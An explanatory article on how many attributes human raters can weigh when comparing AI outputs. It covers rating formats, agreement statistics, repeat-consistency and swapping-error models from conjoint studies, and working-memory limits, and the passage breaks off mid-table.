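# How Many Attributes a Human Rater Can Weigh When Comparing AI Outputs

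## What a rater is asked to do when comparing two outputs

In human evaluation, people judge what an AI system produces. Developers also use automatic metrics and AI judges, but *Evaluation of Text Generation* (Celikyilmaz, Clark and Gao, 2020) describes human verdicts as the gold standard for developing such metrics. In a pairwise comparison, a common form of human evaluation, a person called a rater or annotator sees two outputs and says which is better.

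Two answers to the same question can differ on many attributes, which are any qualities a rater may take into account, such as accuracy, safety, completeness or tone. Often one answer is better on some attributes and worse on others, so someone has to decide how much each difference counts. How many attributes a person can weigh before the judgement becomes unreliable depends a good deal on the task, and the term "human evaluation" covers a wide variety of tasks.

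### Who compares outputs, and what for

Many comparisons become training data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's choices between outputs and fit a reward model to them, a second model that gives any output a number. They then train the language model to write outputs that get high numbers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual record of a choice as a prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one. Some datasets add scores or critiques, but the basic record leaves out the rater's reasons. The same textbook warns that a rater may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong, and the basic record would not show that this had happened.

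Raters also differ in what they care about. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), pooling their choices yields one score that depends partly on how the developers sampled the comparisons and fitted the model, rather than a neutral human preference. If half the raters care mostly about safety and the other half about tone, the fitted score is a blend that may not describe any of them.

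Other teams want a ranking. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), raters listened to pairs of synthetic voices in Indian languages, and the researchers turned the choices into a leaderboard. They refitted it 500 times on resampled data and counted one system as strictly better only when its confidence interval lay entirely above the other's. A ranking can still be accurate when many individual verdicts are wrong, as long as the errors aren't systematic.

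Comparisons can also inform the choice of a product. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, had 149 practising US physicians compare answers from three general-purpose models and from OpenEvidence, a specialised clinical tool. The physicians preferred OpenEvidence on all five attributes, and its win rate exceeded its loss rate by 25 to 39 percentage points in the main analysis. OpenEvidence sent out the surveys, the main set of questions came from its platform, and about half the physicians had accounts with it. However, the physicians did not know which tool had written which answer, and those without accounts also preferred OpenEvidence, though less strongly.

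Safety review is the most demanding task for raters, because a single bad output can matter more than the average. In *Offline-First Quantized AI* (2026), clinicians scored 150 answers from a maternal-health assistant on correctness, completeness, safety, relevance and clarity. The researchers also applied a separate critical-error rule to each answer, since a good average can hide a dangerous answer.

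The raters range from crowdworkers to specialists. Celikyilmaz and colleagues note that judging fluency usually requires only command of the language, while other tasks need expert readers. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 71 studies in health care and found that the most common raters were clinicians from a single specialty, usually in panels of five or fewer.

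### Four forms of the task

In the simplest kind of comparison, the rater makes one overall choice between two outputs. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 annotators read pairs of long research reports side by side and picked one from each pair, with no ties allowed. Their guidelines described four attributes and listed good and bad signs for each, but the annotators recorded only their preference and, optionally, their confidence, so they did all the weighing in their heads. At least three annotators judged each pair, and the result was decided by majority vote.

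A second form asks for a pairwise choice on each attribute. *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023), which evaluates Google's medical language model Med-PaLM 2, used nine questions of this kind, including "Which answer omits more important information?" Raters could pick either answer or declare a tie. They favoured the model's answers over those of physicians on every question except the one about inaccurate or irrelevant content, where the physicians did better. An overall choice would have hidden that exception, but nine separate choices don't settle which answer a patient should get without a rule for combining them.

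Nine questions seemed too many to Hosseini, Sin and colleagues (2024). For *A Benchmark for Long-Form Medical Question Answering*, they started from the Med-PaLM scheme and asked three doctors which criteria overlapped. They merged the extent and likelihood of harm into one question about harm, and missing and unnecessary content into one about efficiency. The final scheme had six comparative questions. Merging shortens the form but doesn't remove all of the weighing. If one answer leaves out a relevant fact and the other rambles, the rater must still weigh those flaws against each other to answer the efficiency question.

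The third form is separate scoring, in which the rater scores each output on each attribute. A stated rule can then combine the scores. Five-point scales are common. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), three annotators gave each of 100 responses five scores from 1 to 5, with both members of a matched pair in view. Separate scores give some indication of how good each output is on its own, which a comparison cannot do because the better of two answers may still be poor.

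A checklist breaks the judgement into smaller items, such as "names the warning signs" or "gives the correct dose", and the rater marks each as met or not. The simplest way to combine the marks is to count them, which gives every item the same weight. In *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* (2026), a study of visual ideas written by language models, annotators compared two responses on one attribute at a time with a checklist beside them. The researchers saw a danger in counting, so they told annotators to treat the checklist as a reminder and never to pick a response because it had more items. Feng and colleagues object more broadly that fixed rubrics, which are checklists or scoring guides written in advance, presuppose what makes an answer good. They cite earlier work in which rubrics were less accurate than direct comparisons, particularly in expert fields.

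Many studies ask raters for both an overall judgement and judgements on separate attributes. Raters in *SpeechCritic* (2026) first chose the better of two speech samples overall, with no ties allowed, and then compared the samples on five attributes, with ties allowed. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* locked the overall choice before raters saw the questions on six attributes, so that they could not change it to fit their later answers. Six clinicians in *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026) scored replies to patients on correctness, completeness, clarity and empathy, and gave a fifth score for overall quality. A design like this provides an overall judgement as well as attribute scores that a rule could combine into one.

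### Attributes in a table and attributes in a text

Much of the evidence on how many attributes people can weigh comes from conjoint studies, a kind of survey experiment that marketing researchers and political scientists use. The respondent compares two or more options, each described by a list of attribute values called a profile. Two health plans might appear as columns in a table, with rows for the monthly price, the share of costs covered and the distance to the nearest clinic. The respondent may find it hard to weigh price against distance, but can read both from the table.

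AI outputs don't come with a table of their attributes, as the options in a conjoint study do. To judge an answer's accuracy, a rater has to read it, pick out its claims and check them against memory or a reference. The rater has to detect attributes that aren't displayed before weighing them. So a finding that people can handle a certain number of rows in a conjoint table doesn't directly apply to the same number of attributes in two pages of prose.

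Detection can take far longer than weighing. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2022) describes a protocol for finding factual errors in generated text in which an annotator took 20 to 30 minutes to check a single 300-word text for this one attribute. The physicians in the study by Feng and colleagues took a median of 127 seconds to submit a comparison of two answers on five attributes, or about 25 seconds per attribute, including reading time. The tasks differ, and a specialist may immediately spot an error that a crowdworker would have to look up. Still, 127 seconds seems too short to check every claim in two answers.

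To judge some attributes, such as completeness, a rater must imagine the full answer and notice what the output leaves out. A medical answer can read well and be correct in every sentence but still omit something the patient needed to know.

The names of inferred attributes are also not used consistently. Gehrmann and colleagues report a survey of 165 text generation papers that evaluated text on 204 named qualities. The surveyors reduced these to 71 distinct criteria and found that "fluency" alone covered 15 different ones. Of the 478 evaluation questions they examined, 279 did not include a definition of the criterion. Two raters given the same word may therefore look for different things, and a form that lists five attributes may in practice involve more.

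A rater can also notice attributes that the form doesn't list, such as length, formatting and a confident manner. Annotators in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), who had 450 comparisons to make, read the responses with the raw formatting symbols showing. They were told not to let headings, bullet points or bold type influence them, which in effect named formatting as an attribute to give no weight.

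### A simple model of the choice

A standard way to describe the weighing is a weighted sum. Number the attributes 1 to n, and let x_k be an output's score on attribute k. The weight w_k is how much a one-point difference on that attribute counts in the rater's overall judgement. The total value of the output is then

V = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + … + w_n x_n

A rater who applied these weights perfectly would always choose the output with the larger V. Real raters waver, most of all when the totals are close, so the model gives a probability instead:

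P(B over A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s(V_B − V_A)))

If the totals are equal, the probability is 50%. The number s sets how steeply the probability moves away from 50% as the gap between the totals widens. A larger s means less choice noise, the random part of a choice. At s = 0, the probability is 50% whatever the outputs are like.

The formula has a long history. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone supposed that a person perceives the strength of each item with some error and picks whichever seems stronger at that moment. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, show how the assumed shape of the error fixes the formula. Errors that follow the familiar bell curve give Thurstone's own model. Errors that follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided relative of the bell curve, give the Bradley–Terry model, in which each item has a positive strength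 π and

P(B over A) = π_B / (π_A + π_B)

Substituting π = exp(sV) for each output and dividing the numerator and denominator by π_B gives the earlier formula. In the Gumbel version, a larger s means a narrower spread of errors. According to *Improving pairwise comparison models using Empirical Bayes shrinkage* (2018), the choice of error curve makes very little practical difference. Bradley–Terry is also the standard basis for training reward models in RLHF, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, so the training method already includes assumptions about how raters choose.

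s and the size of the weights cannot be estimated separately from choices alone, because doubling every weight and halving s leaves each probability the same. Making the weights sum to 1 removes the ambiguity.

The weighted sum also simplifies by treating an increase in score from 2 to 3 as worth the same as one from 4 to 5. It lets strength on one attribute make up for weakness on another, so it cannot represent a veto rule, under which a rater rejects an output for one failure whatever its other merits.

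### Two answers to a medical question

Suppose a patient asks whether it is safe to take a common painkiller with blood-pressure tablets. Answer A gets some of the pharmacology wrong but tells the patient to check with a pharmacist first. Answer B is accurate and clear, but it is brusque and does not warn enough about the risks. A rater scores both from 1 to 5 on six attributes. Five of these are among the six that Yang and colleagues found in health-care studies. Tone replaces their sixth, consistency, because in some studies that means whether a model gives the same response when asked again, which a rater cannot judge from a single pair. The scores and weights are invented.

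| Attribute | Weight | Answer A | Answer B | B's lead after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.30 | 3 | 5 | +0.60 |
| Safety | 0.25 | 5 | 3 | −0.50 |
| Completeness | 0.15 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Relevance | 0.10 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Clarity | 0.10 | 4 | 5 | +0.10 |
| Tone | 0.10 | 4 | 3 | −0.10 |
| Weighted total | 1.00 | 3.95 | 4.05 | +0.10 |

B scores 0.10 higher than A. Under the model, a rater with s = 1 has a 52.5% chance of choosing B. At s = 10 the chance is 73.1%, so even a much steadier rater would pick A more than a quarter of the time.

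The form of the task can also change which output wins, even when the scores stay the same. With separate scoring and these weights, B wins, 4.05 to 3.95. With a pairwise choice on each attribute, B takes accuracy and clarity, A takes safety and tone, and the other two are ties, so counting wins gives a tie overall. A checklist with one item per attribute, ticked for any score of 4 or more, gives A five ticks and B four. The forms differ in how much of the size of each difference they keep and in whether they count all the attributes equally.

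Ignoring one of the six attributes can change the verdict more than ignoring two. If the rater ignores both clarity and tone, B still wins by 0.10, because the differences on those two attributes cancel. If they ignore only clarity, the outputs tie exactly. If they ignore only accuracy, perhaps because they can't check the pharmacology, A wins by 0.50, and at s = 1 the chance of choosing B falls to 37.8%.

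The choice is just as sensitive to the weights. Shifting 0.025 from accuracy to safety, so that each has a weight of 0.275, makes the two answers tie, and shifting any more makes A win, with every score unchanged. Two careful raters could therefore agree on all twelve scores and still choose different answers because they weight the attributes slightly differently.

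## What it means for a comparison to be reliable

Raters who pick different answers only because they weight the attributes differently can still be reliable. Researchers use "reliable" for at least four properties, and a panel can do well on one and badly on another.

Repeat consistency is how often a rater gives the same answer when shown the same comparison twice. Agreement between raters is how often different raters give the same answer to the same comparison. Stability of the average means that a second panel of similar people judging the same outputs would produce about the same win rates or mean scores. Validity means that the judgements track the quality the comparison is supposed to measure. Researchers can check the first three by collecting more judgements, but to check validity they need a standard from outside the panel, such as a verified fact or a known defect.

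### Consistent raters who disagree, and a panel that agrees on the wrong answer

Suppose one rater uses the weights from the table of the two painkiller answers, and a second rater swaps the accuracy and safety weights. The first picks Answer B, and the second picks Answer A by the same margin. If neither ever changes their choice, each has a repeat consistency of 100%, but they disagree on this pair every time. Reading the answers more closely won't resolve the disagreement, because they already agree on what the answers contain.

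Now suppose that 60% of a large pool of raters weigh the attributes as the first rater does, and 40% as the second does. Large panels drawn from this pool will each find that about 60% prefer B, so the average is stable even though many individuals disagree. Whether the average is valid depends on what it is used for. The 60% figure is correct as a measure of what people prefer. But if a hospital has decided that safety should count for more than accuracy, the second rater is applying the hospital's rule and the majority is wrong.

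In the opposite case, all five raters on a panel trust a confident tone. Each prefers a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, and makes the same choice a week later. A second panel from the same pool also makes that choice. Repeat consistency, agreement and stability are all perfect, but validity on this pair is zero, and adding raters from that pool would only make the result look more certain.

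### Measuring agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of comparisons on which two raters give the same answer. With three or more raters, researchers usually average it over all pairs. The measure is easy to understand, but it includes agreement that would arise by chance. Two raters who decide by coin toss agree half the time, and two who each pass 90% of outputs at random agree 82% of the time, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

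Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents on professional tasks, the automated grader and the human raters gave the same pass or fail verdict 96.2% of the time. One side passed 69.1% of the criteria and the other 69.9%, so they would agree by chance 0.691 × 0.699 + 0.309 × 0.301, or 57.6%, of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.962 − 0.576) / (1 − 0.576), or 0.91.

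In a forced choice between two outputs in random order, chance agreement is close to 50%, so kappa is roughly twice the agreement rate minus 1. Agreement of 75% therefore gives a kappa of about 0.5. Fleiss' kappa covers three or more raters. When nearly everything passes, kappa can be low even though raters almost always agree. In *PairPref* (2026), one annotator accepted all 200 pairs and the other accepted 199, which gives 99.5% agreement and a kappa of zero.

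Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item, and D_e is the average disagreement between ratings drawn at random from the whole set. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people chose the more persuasive of two arguments and agreed 56.0% of the time, so D_o is 0.44. D_e is about 0.50, so alpha should be near 1 − 0.44/0.50 = 0.12. The published figure is 0.118.

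Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, and the analyst can choose how to count a disagreement. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) uses the interval version for scores on student answers. This version squares the difference between two scores, so a 4 against a 5 counts as 1 and a 1 against a 5 counts as 16. In that study, agreement on the total score remained good even where one rater diverged sharply from the others on individual criteria, so a good coefficient for the total doesn't rule out disagreement on the criteria.

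How closely two raters seem to agree can depend heavily on the measure used. In *MedSkillAudit* (2026), two experts ranked 75 add-on skills for medical research agents. They gave the same rank to 37.3% of the skills and came within one rank of each other on 74.7%. But their weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was only 0.270. Their intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items, was 0.300. Quoting only the 74.7% would greatly overstate their agreement.

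### The same choice, moments later

The best evidence on repeat consistency comes from conjoint experiments. In *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026) ran 13 surveys with 9,472 respondents in total. Respondents who saw the same pair of profiles twice made the same choice only about 75% of the time, halfway between chance (50%) and perfect consistency.

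The main part of the work reran eight published political science studies, on subjects such as immigration, housing developments and climate agreements. Each of 3,289 people took part in two of the eight. They made five choices, then saw the first pair again with left and right reversed and made a sixth. The share who chose the same option both times ranged from 73.0% to 80.7% across the studies, with a mean of 77%. Nobody reported noticing the repeat. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain much of the inconsistency, since the researchers had already dropped people who failed an attention check.

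People answer ordinary survey questions more consistently. In another survey, Clayton and colleagues asked people to choose between political candidates and also asked them directly about some of the same attributes, such as party and the role of government in the economy, then repeated everything about a week later. Respondents gave the same answer to the direct questions 86.7% to 97.4% of the time, but made the same choice between candidates 79.5% of the time. Weighing attributes against each other may account for much of that gap, although people also have more practice at saying which party they support.

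Consistency varied more between people than between pairs. In two samples from a survey about choosing news articles, respondents aged 55 and over repeated their choices 86% to 87% of the time, while those aged 18 to 24 did so 63% to 66% of the time.

### From inconsistency to error

An inconsistent rater must have given the wrong answer at least once, if there is a right one for that rater. Clayton and colleagues assume that each person does have a settled preference between two profiles and sometimes reports the opposite. Call the chance of this swapping error t, and suppose it is the same for every choice and independent from one showing to the next. A rater repeats an answer either by being right both times or by being wrong both times, so

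repeat consistency = (1 − t)² + t²

Setting this to 0.75 and solving gives t = (1 − √0.5) / 2, or about 0.146, so roughly one reported choice in seven is the opposite of what the person prefers. This error rate is lower than the 25% rate of inconsistency because a single error in either showing makes the two choices disagree.

Swapping errors also make attributes look less important than they are. Suppose 70% of people truly prefer an accurate answer to some rival, and only 40% would still prefer it if it were inaccurate. Accuracy then makes a difference of 30 percentage points. If p is the true share, the observed share is

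p(1 − t) + (1 − p)t = p(1 − 2t) + t

With t = 0.146, the 70% appears as about 64% and the 40% as about 43%. The measured difference is about 21 points instead of 30, because every difference is multiplied by 1 − 2t, which is about 0.71 here.

The shrinkage affects the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which most conjoint studies report. The AMCE is the average change in the chance that people choose an option when one attribute changes and the others vary at random. To correct it, Clayton and colleagues propose repeating one task, working out t from the share of matching answers, and dividing the measured AMCE by 1 − 2t. To correct an observed share, the analyst first subtracts t and then divides by the same factor.

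Comparisons between groups of raters are more likely to mislead. Suppose safety truly shifts specialists' choices by 20 points and crowdworkers' by 25, but specialists have a swapping error of 0.05 and crowdworkers have one of 0.20. The measured effects would be 18 and 15 points, so safety would wrongly appear to matter more to specialists. In the eight replications, correcting for error widened about 82% of the differences between groups, narrowed about 12% and reversed about 5%.

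The correction assumes that an inconsistent answer is a mistake. Under the weighted-sum model with choice noise, a rater whose totals are nearly equal may instead have no firm preference to misreport. In their appendix, Clayton and colleagues accept that researchers should not apply the correction if this model describes their respondents and no swapping occurs. They reject the model for typical conjoint studies because experiments show that people violate the rational choice theory it rests on, but they allow that it may suit some settings. Comparisons of two nearly equal AI outputs seem like a plausible example.

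### Whether error grows with the number of attributes

We can learn little from these data about how the number of attributes affects consistency. The eight replicated designs had between 6 and 13 attributes. The one with 13 had a repeat consistency of 76.5%, close to the mean, while the lowest figure, 73.0%, came from a design with 7. The news survey described each article by two attributes, a source and a headline, and its respondents were consistent about 75% of the time.

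Raters appear as inconsistent with 2 attributes as with 13, but the studies also differed in subject and in how hard the choices were, which could hide any increase in inconsistency from extra attributes. A proper test would vary the number of attributes within one study. The appendix describes an experiment on complexity that found no clear trend, but it varied the length and wordiness of the descriptions and always used six attributes.

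Conflict between attributes had a clearer effect. Clayton and colleagues described candidates by four policy positions and no party label. People's choices were about ten percentage points more consistent a week later when each candidate's positions were all liberal or all conservative than when they were mixed. The researchers regard the mixed candidates as unrealistic, but AI outputs normally mix strengths and weaknesses, so this result may matter more for rating chatbot answers than for studying elections.

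### What a majority vote can and cannot repair

If raters share a preference and make independent errors, a vote removes much of the noise. A majority of three is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

(1 − t)³ + 3(1 − t)²t

With t = 0.146 this comes to 94%, compared with 85% for one rater. "Right" here means only that the vote matches the preference the raters share. When that preference is mistaken, a panel is more likely than one rater to choose the worse output. The table shows how often a panel would identify the better output if a misleading feature, such as a confident tone, made the shared preference favor the worse output in one comparison out of ten.

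| Number of raters | No shared mistakes | Shared mistake in 10% of comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 78% |
| 3 | 94% | 85% |
| 5 | 98% | 88% |
| Very many | 100% | 90% |

Three raters with this bias do no better than one without it, and adding more cannot raise the result above 90%. Agreement between raters is 75% in both columns, so an agreement coefficient could not distinguish the two situations.

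The 94% also depends on errors being equally likely in every comparison. Suppose instead that half the comparisons are so obvious that nobody gets them wrong, and the other half are so hard that everyone guesses. Raters will repeat themselves 100% of the time on the first half and 50% on the second, which again averages to 75%. But now a single rater is right 75% of the time, and so is a majority of three, because three guesses are no better than one. A constant error rate is the most favourable case for a given repeat consistency.

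Clayton and colleagues have some evidence that the rate is nearly constant in conjoint tables. They measured repeat consistency for each of the 48 pairs in the news survey, using two separate samples. Pairs with low consistency in one sample were hardly more likely than chance to have low consistency in the other. With only about 50 respondents per pair in one sample and 100 in the other, they could have missed differences of several points. AI outputs probably vary more in difficulty than pairs of headlines do.

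### Stable averages from unstable raters

Averaging works on scores for much the same reason that voting works on choices. If the typical correlation between two raters' scores is r and their errors are independent, the reliability of the average of k raters is given by the Spearman–Brown formula:

k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

For the two experts in *MedSkillAudit*, r is about 0.30. The average of nine such experts would have a reliability of 0.79, and the average of thirty would reach 0.93, although the individual experts' ratings would be no more alike than before. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), the mean correlation between pairs of the nine annotators was 0.967. The formula predicts a reliability of 0.996 for their average, which matches the figure the study reports.

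A more direct check is to recruit a second panel. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) had 30 new people repeat 30 judgements about probability, and the rank correlation between the old and new averages was 0.98. Researchers can also split one panel at random and compare the halves. *LLMAdBench* (2026) did this for preferences about where adverts appear in chatbot answers and found a reliability of 0.975 for labelled adverts and 0.966 for unlabelled ones. According to the study, these figures don't set a ceiling on human performance. They also don't establish validity, because both halves of a biased panel share the bias.

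A stable average may be enough for a leaderboard, but a safety reviewer deciding on a single output depends on the few people who read it.

### Retests with AI outputs

Retests are much rarer for AI outputs than for conjoint tables. One of the few comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like chatbots to use what they remember about their users. Participants compared pairs of new answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. One answer in each pair was written with access to their personal details and the other without. They could rate either answer "much better" or "slightly better", or rate the two "about the same".

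Ten participants came back after three days and judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer in 51 of the 75 (68.0%). They did so in 34 of the 46 pairs (73.9%) where they had first said "much better", and in 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had first said "slightly better".

Even if the 75 judgements were fully independent, the margin of error on the 68% match rate would span about 57% to 79%. The real range is probably wider, because only ten people made the judgements. The 15-point gap between strong and slight preferences could also be due to chance. And since participants could switch to "about the same", a mismatch was not always a reversal. In a forced choice, a 68% match rate would imply a swapping error of 0.20, but here the true rate of reversals may be lower.

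In a smaller test from *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators scored how similar two responses were, and later scored some pairs again in reverse order. They gave exactly the same score in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 of 24 for form and 19 of 24 for meaning. They also gave identical responses the top score in 46 of 48 checks, so they were evidently paying attention.

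The retests suggest that raters of AI outputs contradict themselves about as often as respondents in conjoint studies, and perhaps a little more. The samples are too small to support a firmer conclusion.

The memory study treated slight preferences as too noisy and tested its reward model only on strong ones. The model predicted 72.8% of those choices, which the paper describes as approaching the retest rate of 73.9%. But a model could score higher than the retest rate, because retesting compares one noisy choice with another, whereas a model that knew each person's true preference would be compared with only one noisy choice. If the 73.9% came from swapping errors in a forced choice, the error rate t would be about 0.15 and a perfect model would score about 85%. For the same reason, an AI judge can match a human majority more often than humans match each other. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, the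 judge matched the majority 72.0% of the time, while people agreed with each other 56.0% of the time.

The same reward model also shows how a shared bias could affect ratings. More headings and greater length were the strongest predictors that someone would prefer an answer, ahead of whether the remembered details were relevant to the question. People may really like long answers with headings, which is a legitimate finding in a study of preference. But in a comparison meant to measure accuracy, that taste would bias all the raters in the same direction.

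### How often raters of AI outputs agree

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) had professionals compare work by AI models with work by human experts on realistic tasks from 44 occupations. The professionals were not told which was which, although they could sometimes recognize a model by its style. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The graders considered correctness, and often structure, style, formatting and relevance as well.

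Two professionals who judged the same work agreed 70.8% of the time by the study's measure. The measure scores a win for the model as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and subtracts the difference between two graders' scores from 1, so a win and a tie count as half agreement. Agreement by chance depends on how the verdicts are spread. If graders gave the model 40% wins, 40% losses and 20% ties at random, their expected agreement would be 52%. With 20% wins, 60% losses and 20% ties, it would be 60%. A kappa-style correction for chance would turn the 70.8% into 0.39 in the first case and 0.27 in the second.

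Patwardhan and colleagues say that kappa and alpha are "less directly applicable" to these ordered scores. That seems too cautious, since weighted kappa and the ordered forms of alpha exist for such data. Agreement was highest for the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell from an expert's. This fits the idea that error depends on the gap between two outputs, so agreement may fall as models improve even if the raters are just as good.

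In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three raters judged each of 400 pairs of replies from AI caregivers in conversations about dementia care. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three annotators compared 100 pairs of reasoning paths under a detailed protocol. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) is a public training set of 40,476 comparisons covering general questions, science, code and several languages.

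| Study | What people judged | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *STATe-of-Thoughts* | Which argument is more persuasive | Percentage agreement | 56.0% |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Professional work | Agreement with half credit for ties | 70.8% |
| *MKA* | Single pass-or-fail criteria | Percentage agreement | 99.8% |
| *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* | Replies in dementia care | Fleiss' kappa | 0.52 |
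| *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* | Reasoning paths | Fleiss' kappa | 0.71 |
| *HelpSteer3-Preference* | General, science, code and multilingual answers | Weighted kappa | 0.890 |

The last figure is not as far above the others as it appears. The weighted kappa in HelpSteer3-Preference penalises disagreement by the squared distance between two ratings on a scale of preference strength. Two raters who narrowly favour opposite answers are close together on that scale, so their disagreement lowers the kappa only slightly. The figure also describes the finished dataset, so any removal of outlying ratings before release would have raised it.

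*Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* takes its kappa of 0.71 as a sign that the task is "objectively decidable rather than a matter of taste". Agreement alone can't establish that, because people with the same taste or the same detailed instructions will also agree.

Moderate agreement also doesn't show that raters want different things. Two raters who always repeat their own choices but prefer the same answer in only 70% of pairs will agree 70% of the time. Two raters who share a preference in 90% of pairs but each have a repeat consistency of 75% will also agree 70% of the time, because they agree on 75% of the pairs where their preferences match and, through errors, on 25% of the rest. In the first case, someone needs to decide how much each attribute should count, while the second mostly requires more votes on each comparison. A developer can distinguish the two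 cases only by having the raters judge the same pairs again.

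## How much a person can hold in mind and combine

Experiments support fairly well the claim that people can hold only a few items in mind at once. The best-known estimates are seven and four, though neither is a count of attributes. A common argument for short rating forms concludes from this limit that a rater can weigh only a few attributes against each other. The argument applies only to some judgements, because others don't require the rater to hold all the attributes in mind at once.

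### Miller's seven

The number seven comes from Miller's (1956) review, *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, which covered two different kinds of experiment. In the first, people heard or saw one item and had to say which member of a known set it was. Psychologists call this absolute judgement because the person has nothing to compare the item with. Listeners who identified tones by pitch never confused two or three tones, rarely confused four, and often confused five or more.

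Miller expressed such results in bits. One bit is enough to tell two equally likely possibilities apart, two bits are enough for four, and three for eight. Performance on pitch levelled off at 2.5 bits, or about six tones. The average across the attributes he reviewed, including loudness, saltiness and the size of squares, was 2.6 bits, which he translated into about 6.5 categories.

This seven is the number of values people can tell apart on a single attribute, so we can't infer from it how many attributes a person can judge. It is somewhat relevant to how many points a rating scale should have, and Miller remarked that the pitch results fitted psychologists' habit of using seven-point scales.

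He also reviewed a few experiments that combined attributes. When people judged two attributes together, their total capacity was well below the sum of their capacities for each alone, which means they judged the attributes less accurately together than separately.

| What people judged together | Sum of the separate capacities (bits) | Measured capacity (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal and vertical position of a dot | 6.5 | 4.6 |
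| Saltiness and sweetness | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| Pitch and loudness | 4.8 | 3.1 |

In one experiment, listeners heard sounds that varied in six ways, such as pitch, loudness, duration and location, with five possible values for each. They rated every sound on all six attributes and conveyed 7.2 bits in total, enough to identify about 150 sounds without error. That averages 1.2 bits per attribute, compared with the 2.3 needed to tell five values apart. In a related test with eight attributes and only two values each, listeners conveyed 6.9 of a possible 8 bits. So people can judge eight attributes at once if each requires only a crude distinction. Miller concluded that adding attributes raises the total but lowers the accuracy on each one. He suspected a limit of around ten attributes but said he had "no objective evidence" for it.

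The second kind of experiment measured memory span by having people repeat back a list they had just heard. They managed about nine binary digits or five one-syllable words. The span is often close to seven items, but Miller called it "a fundamental mistake" to treat this as the same limit as the one on absolute judgement. Absolute judgement is limited by the amount of information, while memory span is limited by the number of items, almost regardless of how much information each one carries.

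The first limit may constrain pairwise comparisons less, because they require relative judgement, which Miller listed as one way around it. A rater who hesitates between a 5 and a 6 for clarity may still see at once which of two answers is clearer.

### Cowan's four

Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, later reviewed a wide range of experiments and lowered the estimate of memory capacity to about four chunks, with averages between three and five. A chunk is a group of items that a person links using existing knowledge. For example, someone who recognises FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS can hold the letters FBICBSIBMIRS in mind as four chunks instead of twelve separate letters.

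An attribute on a rating form may take up more or less than one chunk in working memory. An experienced pharmacist might see a wrong dose and a missing warning as one familiar problem, a dangerous prescription. A novice might have to remember the dose, the correct dose and the missing warning separately, even though the form lists only two attributes, accuracy and safety.

Cowan also excluded two kinds of task. In the first, the display stays visible while people respond, so they can report what they have in mind and then look again for more. In the second, people must store items and work on them at the same time, and the work takes up some of the capacity. Tasks of the second kind can be hard even with only three items. Rating AI outputs has both features. Raters can look back at the text on the screen, which would raise their limit above four, but they also have to read and check while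 remembering, which would lower it.

Psychologists still argue about the limit. Cowan listed seven opposing views, including that time, rather than the number of items, limits memory, and that different kinds of material have separate limits. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* describes a growing consensus that attention is the limited resource, but also continuing disagreement among researchers about how to define and measure it.

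A rater comparing two outputs may find it harder to keep track of which output had which feature than to remember the features. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, had people remember word lists of varying length and then tested them on a randomly chosen word. People made more errors on longer lists, mostly by confusing the right word with another from the same list. They hardly ever gave a word they hadn't seen, so they had remembered the words but lost track of which belonged where.

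Six attributes and two answers make twelve such links. A rater could remember that one of the painkiller answers lacked a proper warning, attach the omission to the wrong answer, and so choose the one they like less. Some swapping errors may arise this way. However, Oberauer's experiments used word lists, and nobody appears to have traced raters' errors to this cause.

### Keeping a running tally

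Even a strict limit of four chunks would not stop a person from weighing six attributes, because a weighted sum doesn't require them all at once. The rater can take one attribute, judge how far one answer leads on it, adjust for its weight, add the result to a tally and forget the details. If T is the tally so far, the next attribute k changes it to

T + w_k (x_Bk − x_Ak)

where x_Ak and x_Bk are the two answers' scores on that attribute and w_k is its weight. Applied to the two painkiller answers, with the scores and weights used earlier, the procedure runs like this:

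| Attribute considered | B's lead after weighting | Running tally |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +0.60 | +0.60 |
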